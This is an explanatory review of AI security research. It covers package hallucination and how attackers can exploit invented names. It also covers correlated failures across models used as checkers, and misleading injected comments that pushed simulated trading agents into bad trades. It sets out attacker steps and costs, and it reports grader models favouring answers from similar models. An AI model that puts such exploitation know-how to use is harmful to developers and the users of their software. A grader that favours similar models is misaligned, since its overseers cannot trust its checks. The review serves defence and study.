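Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models of the time for *We Have a Package for You!*, a paper they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The commercial models were all from OpenAI, and on average 5.2% of the packages they recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for the open models.

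The researchers then picked 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and sent each one ten more times. The same name appeared again in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts, in more than one run for 58%, and in none for 39%. These figures imply that a name seen once had a 46% to 57% chance of appearing in any further run. By comparison, in tests by Hughes and colleagues, jailbreaks that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time.

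An attacker can do better than this average by rerunning each prompt and dropping the names that do not recur. A name that appears in fewer than 74% of runs has less than a 5% chance of appearing in all of ten runs. Random sampling therefore gives little protection against the most persistent names, at least when the victim and the attacker use the same prompt.

Lowering a model's temperature somewhat reduces how often it invents packages. In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's models invented only slightly more packages at a temperature of 1 than at 0, but far more at 2, with rates of 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4. The open models accepted temperatures up to 5, and at the highest settings they named more invented packages than real ones. A high temperature should also make each invented name harder to predict, but that is of little use if the code stops working.

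A model still invents packages at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defences on small open models. Always picking the most probable token gave the best average balance between avoiding invented names and recommending useful packages. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) found that temperature made no significant difference in the programming language Rust, with four models inventing packages at rates between 16% and 26% at every setting, including 0.

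### Different questions and set-ups

Victims rarely type exactly what the attacker typed, and how often a model invents packages depends heavily on the request. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and let it try again once if a detector flagged a package in its answer. The detector never flagged both attempts on routine data-engineering tasks, but it did on 73% of the requests in the model's worst group. More than a third of the 300 requests were designed to provoke invented packages. Hillah and colleagues found almost no invented packages when six models worked on realistic tasks, and they describe the problem as rare.

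Studies disagree partly because they count invented packages differently. Python programs often load a package under a different name from the one used to install it, so a checker that looks up the loading name in the registry can mistake a real package for an invented one. Djire and colleagues found that earlier methods had also counted Python's built-in modules as inventions, which overstated the invention rate by up to 9.4 percentage points.

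Whether an invented name does any harm depends on the victim's set-up. An agent with permission to install packages can run the attacker's code before anyone has read the name. In Rust, code that mentions a package does not download it until someone also lists it in a separate file. Human review does not reliably prevent harm, though. Spracklen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a researcher registered a package under an invented name, and people downloaded it and built it into other software.

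### Five models from 2026

In November 2026, the independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov published corrected results from a repeat of the 2024 study with five newer models (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). The models came out between October 2025 and March 2026, so they are older than today's flagships. Each answered the original set of about 40,000 questions once, producing 199,840 outputs in total. Churilov counted a name as invented only if it was missing from the registry when the model wrote it, and removed most of the cases in which correct code used a package's import name.

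| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Outputs with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, does not stand out as the open models did in 2024. The commercial models have hardly improved on the best model in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 3.59%. The new models may have seen the questions during training, which would make their rates look too low. Rates were 2.3% to 3.1% for questions that programmers had asked on Stack Overflow and 4.8% to 5.4% for questions that a model had written from package descriptions.

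### How many names the models share

To measure how far two models invent the same names, Churilov divided the number of names that both invented by the number that at least one of them invented:

overlap = (names that both models invented) / (names that either model invented)

If one model invents six names and another invents five, with two names in common, the lists contain nine different names and the overlap is 2/9, or 0.22. The average over all pairs of the five models was also 0.22. If two models with this overlap invent the same number of names, an attacker who registers all of one model's names also registers about 36% of the other's.

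Belonging to the same family made little difference. The two Claude models had an overlap of 0.18, close to the lowest of any pair, while the highest, 0.34, was between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Raj and Sahu concluded the opposite after a test in which the larger Llama 3.3 70B took over whenever Llama 3.1 8B kept failing. The larger model also failed in 71 of 85 cases, which they attribute to the shared family. But they did not try a replacement from another family, and these requests may have been hard for any model. The larger model could also have failed by inventing a different name from the smaller model's.

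In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. That figure counts names across a whole group, whereas the overlap compares two models at a time, so the difference between them does not prove that models have become more alike. The 2024 group also included many weak models, which probably added many one-off names to the total of 205,474. Zheng and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.16 for invented names in Rust, but 0.44 when models mistook part of an existing library for a separate package, so models seem to share misunderstandings of real software more than pure inventions.

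The five 2026 models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These were under 5% of the 2,282 invented names, but they came up far more often than the rest in Churilov's counts.

| Invented names | Number | Mentions | Mentions per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all five models | 104 | 2,699 | 26 |
| From one to four models | 2,178 | 3,664 | 1.7 |

The 104 shared names account for 42% of all invented mentions. Using several models therefore removes much of the exposure, but less than the overlap of 0.22 suggests, because an attacker would register the most frequent names first, and those tend to be shared. On the earlier question of wording, a name with 26 mentions must have come up in answers to several different questions, because each model answered each question only once.

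An attacker could not use all 104 names. Four are in a part of npm owned by an organisation, so outsiders cannot register them. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 of the names on an earlier, longer version of the list available, but did not say which. An attacker who registered a single available name could still reach users of models from four companies.

### A cheap attack that few people try

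Churilov's pipeline estimated the cost of querying the models at $1,160, or about 51 cents per invented name, and registering a name is free. In the earlier worked example, finding a flaw cost $50,000. Replacing that figure with $1,160 and keeping the other values the same would lower the attacker's break-even point from 17,200 copies to 400. Writing the malicious code and using what it steals would cost extra.

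But within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so the number of attacks could be between 1 and 23. Researchers and defenders also sometimes reserve such names.

On April 30, 2026, a day after privately reporting the shared names to PyPI and the security company Socket, Churilov accidentally put the list in a public code repository, where it stayed until November 7. This allowed Churilov to test whether attackers were simply unaware of the names. The other invented names had never been public, so if attackers were looking for such lists, they should have registered more of the published names than of the unpublished ones.

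Names that all five models invent may attract registrations for other reasons, such as sounding plausible. Churilov therefore compared them mainly with names that exactly four models had invented, matching the two groups by frequency and length. None of the 87 published names in this comparison had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished names, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% interval −6.9 to +2.5).

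The interval makes a large effect of publication unlikely. But the experiment could have missed a smaller effect that still mattered, since a rise of 2.5 percentage points would more than triple a registration rate of 1%. Churilov calculated that groups of this size could reliably reveal only a jump from 1% to about 10.5%. The list may also have had few readers, since an archived copy was downloaded only 20 times. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a list of available names circulated widely among criminals.

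Attackers are willing to upload malware. Spracklen and colleagues cite a count of 245,000 malicious packages discovered in 2023. Older tricks that exploit a weakness many people share, such as registering common misspellings of popular packages, still worked, so attackers may have had little reason to change their methods.

### Names that have already carried malware

Churilov also found that the models still recommended at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the tests, even though the registries had removed the malicious packages. npm had replaced 13 of these packages with harmless placeholders, which keep attackers from reusing the names. The other ten packages were on PyPI and are gone. Their names would be more worrying if PyPI let anyone register them again.

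This history does not show that the attackers got the names from a model. They may have chosen names that resembled real packages, and the models may have arrived at them in the same way. More than half of the 104 shared names differ from a real package's name by a single character.

A campaign in August 2026 may be a larger exception to the low rate of attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reported nearly 800 malicious npm packages that gave attackers remote control of Windows, Mac and Linux machines. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* says the names appeared to be either AI inventions or randomly generated look-alikes. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes an attacker who seemed to be automatically combining a few recurring terms with other words, which would produce hundreds of names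 without relying on a model's mistakes. Asking several models ordinary coding questions and checking whether they recommend these packages would help determine whether the names came from models.

### Protection at the registry

Checking that a package exists before installing it offers no protection once an attacker has registered the name. Half of the 179 package mentions that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged as suspicious referred to packages that existed on PyPI. Hillah and colleagues added checks on a package's age, author and number of releases. These raised ten warnings that a simple existence check missed, all about two packages, neither of which they judged to be malicious.

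Developers can also train a model to invent fewer names. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a small DeepSeek model on its valid answers, which cut its rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%. However, its score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. Retraining protects only the users of that model, and only once they have the new weights.

If a registry blocks a name, nobody can exploit it, whichever model suggests it. This also protects people who run old weights on their own machines, whom a model's developer can't reach. PyPI already prohibits some names. In an online discussion, *Slopsquatting for the common good*, one participant had registered many plausible names to keep attackers from taking them. Another replied that this broke PyPI's terms and that the right course was to ask its administrators to prohibit the names. Others objected that reserving names in bulk gets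 in the way of legitimate projects that want them.

Registries can also work out which names to block first. Every attempt to install a missing package leaves a failed request in their logs, so they can see which invented names people try to install. They would have to keep those logs private, because an attacker could use them as a list of targets. Blocking the 104 shared names would have covered 42% of the invented mentions in Churilov's sample. The remaining mentions would be harder to block in advance, because they were spread over 2,178 names, most of which appeared only once or twice.

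## How to choose a mix of models and measure its independence

An operator that adds a second model can either split its users between the two models or run both on every request and act only if they agree. Splitting users exposes some of them whenever either model fails, while requiring agreement is safe unless both models fail on the same input.

### Splitting users or requiring agreement

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and replaces half of them with Qwen3 VL 235B. In the transfer test from the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B. The average failure rate would rise to about 28%, so an attack picked at random from that test would succeed on about 2,800 copies on average, instead of 250.

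The operator gets little in return. Suppose for simplicity that an attack either always works on a model or never does. With the strong model alone, an attack has a 2.5% chance of reaching every user. After the split, it reaches everyone only if it works on both models. Attacks found on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. At similar rates, the chance of reaching everyone would fall only to between 1.1% and 2.0%, while the chance of reaching at least half the users would rise from 2.5% to about 54%.

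Splitting users between models makes more sense when the models are similarly strong. The average failure rate then stays the same, an exploit that works on only one model reaches only half the users, and the attacker has to find another exploit to reach the rest. An operator with one strong and one weak model could still use the weak one for tasks where a failure would do little harm.

Requiring agreement works differently. Suppose a payment goes through only if two models approve it, and an attack fools each model with probability p. If it has fooled the first, it fools the second with probability p + r(1 − p), where r is the failure correlation. Multiplying the two gives

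chance that both fail = p² + rp(1 − p)

If each model fails 10% of the time (p = 10%), both fail together 1% of the time if their failures are independent and 5.5% of the time if r is 0.5. If r is 1, they fail together 10% of the time, so the second model adds nothing.

If two models must both approve a payment, a weak second model can't make theft easier, because the attacker still has to beat the strong one. With Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 VL, an attack would succeed between 1.1% and 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Opus 4.5 alone. But the failure correlation is misleading for such an unequal pair, because it could not exceed about 0.15 even if Qwen3 VL failed every time Opus 4.5 did. A tester should therefore report how often the models fail together, as well as the correlation.

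Requiring two models to agree doubles the computing, and if each model wrongly rejects 2% of legitimate payments, the pair may reject up to 4%. An attacker who only wants to stop payments has to fool just one of the models. The rule also needs decisions that software can compare, such as whether to approve a transfer. It is hard to apply to written text because two models will rarely write the same paragraph.

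A majority vote among more models blocks fewer legitimate requests, but if the models are weak, it can fail more often than one of them alone. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested attacks on models that grade other models' answers. The attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time on Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable open-weight model, and 19.3% of the time on a majority vote of seven different models. Variety alone can't explain this improvement. If all seven had been as weak as Gemma and had failed independently, at least four would have failed together about 92% of the time. The other members must have been much harder to fool, so comparing the committee with its strongest member would be more informative.

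### Measuring how alike two models' mistakes are

Two accurate models usually give the same answer simply because both are right. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. A measure called error consistency removes this expected overlap:

error consistency = (observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

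If the two models' results match on 91% of the questions, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. For two models with the same failure rate, error consistency equals the failure correlation r, so these two are both wrong on 5.5% of the questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed this measure in two ways. Theirs treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer, not just their final choices. They call it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. For multiple-choice questions, the two quantities it needs are

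observed agreement = average over questions of Σ_o p₁(o) × p₂(o)

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct answer, and k is the number of options. CAPA combines observed and expected agreement the same way error consistency does. Suppose two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 70% on questions with four options. Their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, so an observed agreement of 0.76 gives a CAPA of 0.5. A value of 0 means the models agree as much as independent models of the same accuracy would.

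The better measure depends on how the operator uses the models. If the operator splits work between them, any harmful failure counts, even if one model leaks a file and the other makes a false payment, so error consistency is more suitable. If both models have to approve the same payment, the attacker needs them to make the same mistake, which is closer to what CAPA measures.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary check suggested that using a different architecture might not be enough to avoid it.

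*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if models guess at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

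These figures do not show how often both models are wrong. The random baseline is also too low for most tests, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who guessed would probably agree more often than chance too.

The reasons for the similarity seem to differ between the two leaderboards. On Hugging Face, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often when both were wrong, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in both models' accuracy added about 13. Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee variety. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

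Similar mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had models grade answers without seeing the correct solutions. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine graders tended to favour models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A model that approves payments proposed by another model is likewise likely to miss errors it would have made itself.

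### Why difficult questions make models look alike

Models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models never fail on nine questions out of 11, and each fails 55% of the time on the other two, independently of the other model. Each model fails on 10% of all questions, and both fail on 5.5%, so the correlation between their failures, r, is 0.5. Yet on any given question, one model's failure doesn't make the other's more likely.

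Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general rule, which comes from earlier work on software reliability:

chance that both fail = (average failure rate of model 1) × (average failure rate of model 2) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two models' failure rates rise and fall together across inputs. It is positive when inputs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Knight and Leveson explained the shared mistakes in their separately written programs the same way.

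Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to separate difficulty from other causes of joint failure. The data covered 395 models and 27,842 test questions, and the median CAPA between pairs of models was 0.498. Zinner then fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

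where b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. After subtracting these predictions from the actual results, Zinner checked whether the remaining errors still went together. The median correlation was −0.018, which is practically zero.

This result can be consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, although they concluded that difficulty did not explain their trend. Differences in difficulty within the harder and easier groups could still cause most of the joint failures. Zinner removed those differences too, by estimating the difficulty of each question separately.

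The raw figure still matters to an operator who relies on agreement. In the example with 11 questions, both models fail together 5.5% of the time, whether or not difficulty is the reason. The adjusted figure helps the operator decide whether to replace one of the models. If difficulty is the only cause, another model of the same strength will probably fail on the same questions, so the operator needs a stronger model or a different kind of check. Difficulty also helps attackers, because they can choose the input. In the example, an attacker who used only the two hard questions would beat both models 30% of the time.

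The adjustment can also hide a shared flaw, because it estimates a question's difficulty from the same models whose failures it compares. If every model had learned the same false fact, all of them would fail on questions about it, and the method would record those questions as hard. Results from people could help distinguish hard questions from shared flaws, because a question that people find easy but every model gets wrong suggests a shared flaw.

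Zinner published the study on the website Future Shock and released summaries of the evidence, but not the models' individual answers, so other researchers cannot recompute the main results. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare. But Zinner also sent 1,500 new questions to ten models and found a small remaining correlation of 0.068 between models from different families. Zinner had predicted that changing the source of a model's information would make failures more independent than changing the model would, but reported that changing the model helped more in both tests.

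The safest conclusion is that a high CAPA does not by itself prove that models share a hidden flaw. The study provides much weaker evidence that they don't share one. It also offers little support for choosing models by company, because when Zinner grouped models by which questions they failed, the groups matched the models' developers barely better than chance.

### When every model receives the same bad input

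Ordinary test questions do not show what happens when somebody interferes with the input. In one of Zinner's experiments, a severe conflict between instructions raised the rate of joint failure 4.3-fold (interval 3.4 to 5.9). This is the result closest to a prompt injection, but it does not alone show that the models became more correlated, because two independent models that each fail twice as often will fail together four times as often. Milder errors in shared information or instructions had no clear effect on recent models.

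A follow-up experiment kept the average failure rate almost constant. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) gave eight AI services 1,677 tasks, each containing an error to find and correct in a set format. All eight services received the same version of the error in one condition, while in the other each received a version picked at random from the same pool.

| Outcome | Separate errors | Same error |
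|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| At least four of the eight services failed | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| All eight failed | 4.6% | 7.0% |

If the services had been independent, all eight would have failed on at most about 1.5% of tasks. Most of the excess over that rate appeared even when they received different errors, probably because some tasks were hard for all of them. When they received the same error, all eight failed on 40 more tasks. An operator who looked only at the average would have missed this. However, the study did not meet the success criterion Zinner had set in advance, and the comparison of all-eight failures was added later, so it needs repeating.

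Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied the same problem in a simulated financial market. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and recorded how much each model bought or sold. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the asset's true value, so they subtracted the part of each model's trading that this gap explained. They compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models.

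The more capable two models were, the more closely their remaining behaviour matched. Capability and shared provider together explained 47% to 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on how capability was measured, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging many models' decisions could remove only about half of the variation in a single model's behaviour because the shared part doesn't cancel out, as the earlier variance formula predicts.

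The finding about providers is weaker than the one about capability. Ross and colleagues list two models from each of four companies, so with seven models, only three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider. That is too few to rule out a moderate effect. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent comparisons would.

In the market simulation, AI agents traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the agents kept the price closer to the true value, and more agents kept it closer still. Then the researchers gave every agent eight misleading comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower estimate. When agents did all the trading, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its level with random traders alone. The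 share of agents' trades that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This resembles an attack through a news feed that many agents read. But each simulated market contained only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture would have done better. The researchers also didn't give different agents different comments, which would have shown how much of the damage came from all the agents making the same mistake. Ross and colleagues expect mixing models wouldn't help much, because the misleading comments would influence every model that read them. Operators can test this by sending the same altered document to each model they are considering.

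### Testing a pair before relying on it

An operator can measure how independent two models are by sending both the same inputs, with the prompts and tools they will have in real use, and counting how often both fail. If each fails on 10% of inputs, 1,000 inputs should produce about ten joint failures if the models are independent, and about 55 if the correlation between their failures (r) is 0.5. If each fails on only 1%, the expected numbers are 0.1 and five, so the test would probably reveal a strong correlation but could easily miss a weaker one. The inputs should include attacks developed against both models at once, because two models can be nearly independent on ordinary questions and still be vulnerable to the same exploit.

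When one model checks another's work, Ghanem suggests a ratio that is easier to interpret than a correlation:

ratio = (checker's miss rate on the first model's own mistakes) / (checker's miss rate on mistakes from elsewhere)

If the checker misses 30% of the first model's mistakes but only 10% of comparable mistakes that testers planted, the ratio of the two miss rates is 3. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the checker is especially good at catching this model's errors. The planted mistakes must be as hard to notice as the real ones. Otherwise, the ratio reflects the difference in difficulty.

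Ghanem also lists what two AI systems may share: training data, the earlier models their weights came from, training methods, tools and prompts, and methods of checking results. Buying a model from a second company usually changes the training methods and sometimes the earlier models. It changes the training data little, since most companies use much of the same public text, and it doesn't change the operator's own prompts and tools. Software that applies fixed rules differs from a language model in more of these ways than a second language model does, so it can independently check for the kinds of error its rules cover.

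### When everyone chooses the better model

A shared model can also lower the quality of decisions even when nobody attacks it and it is more accurate than the alternatives. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple job market. Two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate and gives both firms the same ranking. Under two conditions, there is always a level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it. The conditions are that the firm choosing second does better with a fresh ranking than with the runner-up from the first firm's ranking, and that it does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

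A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm's own ranking puts the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, regardless of who has already been hired. The algorithm does so 60% of the time, but when it is wrong, it puts that candidate second only 30% of the time. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

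| This firm uses | The other firm uses its own ranking | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 37.5% | 35% |
| The algorithm | 45% | 36% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it, and each ends up with a 36% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate instead of 37.5%. The chance that either firm hires that candidate falls from 75% to 72%. When the algorithm ranks someone too low, both firms often miss that person, whereas a second independent ranking gives them another chance. The combined chance is highest, at 80%, when only one firm uses the algorithm. But the other firm could then do slightly better by switching to it too, so the arrangement doesn't last.

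The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with three candidates, the firms' combined result was about 4% worse than without the algorithm. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing an algorithm has no effect or helps.

Five years later, one of the two, Raghavan, returned to the question with Hedden and found less to worry about. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the objection that a shared algorithm shuts some people out of work altogether. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be without a job whichever algorithms employers use. A candidate whom the first firm ranks second may well get the next firm's job. The algorithms can still change who is left out, but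 it isn't clear that sharing one makes the outcome less fair.

They also ran simulations with 1,000 candidates in which each estimate of a candidate's ability contained random error. Firms hired the best people when a single algorithm pooled all their separate estimates. Separate algorithms did nearly as well. A shared algorithm without pooled estimates did worst because it had only one estimate for each candidate, not because firms shared it. But the simulations assumed that the firms' errors were independent, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is true of either people or algorithms.

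Market pressure may also limit the damage. If firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, they achieve at least half the best possible total, and usually much more, because a firm gains by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the losses in a related model and also finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

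*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 3 million applicants to test whether screening algorithms from the same few suppliers lead employers to reject the same people, and members of the same racial groups. Such a pattern would not contradict Hedden and Raghavan, because the same people can be rejected repeatedly even if the number of jobs is fixed. It also would not prove that the shared algorithms caused the rejections, since the same applicants might have fared badly with separate ones.

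Kim and colleagues examined both repeated rejection and the quality of hires in simulations with real CVs and language models. When 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.3%. But when each firm could hire only one person, accuracy mattered more than variety. The firms made the best hires by using the latest models, one from each of several companies, even though these models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random selection. Having every firm use the same randomly chosen model gave the worst hires of any arrangement with language models.

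Most of this work leaves out attackers. The closest equivalent is an applicant who learns to score higher with an algorithm without being better at the job. Hedden and Raghavan note that such gaming is most rewarding when there is only one algorithm. Pooling scores can discourage it, because if a firm averages ten independent scores, a trick that adds 20 points to one of them adds only two to the average. That protection disappears if the trick works on all ten. For language models, whether it does depends on how well exploits transfer between models.

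### What each option protects

In the earlier worked example, with a 30% success rate and a gain of $10 per theft, the attack became profitable once it could reach about 17,200 copies. The table shows roughly how each option changes that number, assuming finding the exploit still costs the same.

| Option | Copies needed for the attack to pay | Main cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
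| A more robust model that fails 2.5% of the time | about 333,000 | Possibly a higher price | Every copy, if someone finds an exploit that works |
| An equal split between two models with no shared flaws | about 34,500 | A second system to test and maintain | Half the users, whenever either model fails |
| Agreement between two models, r = 0.5 | about 27,000 pairs | Twice the computing, more blocked requests | Everyone, if an exploit beats both |
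| Agreement between two independent models | 62,500 pairs | The same | The same |
| A limit that reduces each theft to $1 | 250,000 | Staff time to approve larger payments | Small thefts, and harm that involves no payment |

Requiring correlated models to agree raises the attacker's threshold less than a split does, and much less than a better model or a strict limit. This result depends on the chosen numbers, but the reason for it applies more widely. Requiring a second model of the same strength to agree multiplies the attacker's success rate by p + r(1 − p), which is 0.65 here. A limit can cut the attacker's gain by any factor the operator is willing to accept.

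Repeated attempts make the difference larger. If an attacker can try ten times in fresh sessions and the attempts are independent, even the model with a 2.5% failure rate has a 22% chance of failing at least once. A daily limit on payments caps the loss however often the attacker succeeds, and if ordinary software enforces the limit, it doesn't depend on any model reading a request correctly. But the limit doesn't protect a patient from false medical advice. Of the options in the table, only a stronger model or a second opinion helps with that kind of harm.

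Most operators should therefore first limit what any model may do, then choose the most robust model they can afford. Agreement between checkers is worth requiring for rare decisions with serious consequences, such as large transfers, especially if one of the checkers isn't a language model. Splitting work between two models is most useful to an organisation that must keep part of its service running, and only if the second model is nearly as strong as the first. A split also helps during an outage, even if the models' weights aren't independent.

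### Who can choose the mix

An operator can choose its own models, but it can't diversify the whole market. If a bank moves 2,000 copies from the most popular model to another, an exploit for the popular model can still reach almost as many copies across the market. The bank pays for the change, and the other banks gain almost nothing.

The move may still benefit the bank itself. In the worked example, an attacker would earn only $5,800 from a model with 2,000 copies, far less than the $50,000 it costs to find the exploit. This is the security version of Hedden and Raghavan's argument that firms gain from being different. But the bank also has reasons to stay with the majority. A popular model usually gets more testing, its developer can spread the cost of fixes over more customers, and an exploit for it may work on the rarer model anyway. Ross and colleagues see a collective action problem,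 because each operator has a reason to choose the most capable model even if everyone would be safer with more variety.

Anyone trying to change the mix for a whole market would need to know which models fail together. Kim and colleagues suggest that leaderboards publish correlations between models, calculated from the answers they already collect. Ross and colleagues want regulators to examine groups of models as well as individual ones, as financial regulators do with banks. A cap on each company's market share, like the one Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems, could still leave several suppliers whose models fail on the same inputs.

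Insurers have a more direct interest in the independence of models than most operators do, because one insurer may have to pay for failures at many companies at once. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen recommends that companies trace which models, data sources and infrastructure each of their systems depends on, since two products from different sellers may run on the same model.

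An insurer could use such records to see which models its customers rely on, and ask what those models are allowed to do. It could then estimate its largest loss from one exploit by adding the limits on payments at every customer that uses the same model. The estimate would be too low if the exploit transferred to other models, so the insurer would also need test results for the most common pairs of models.
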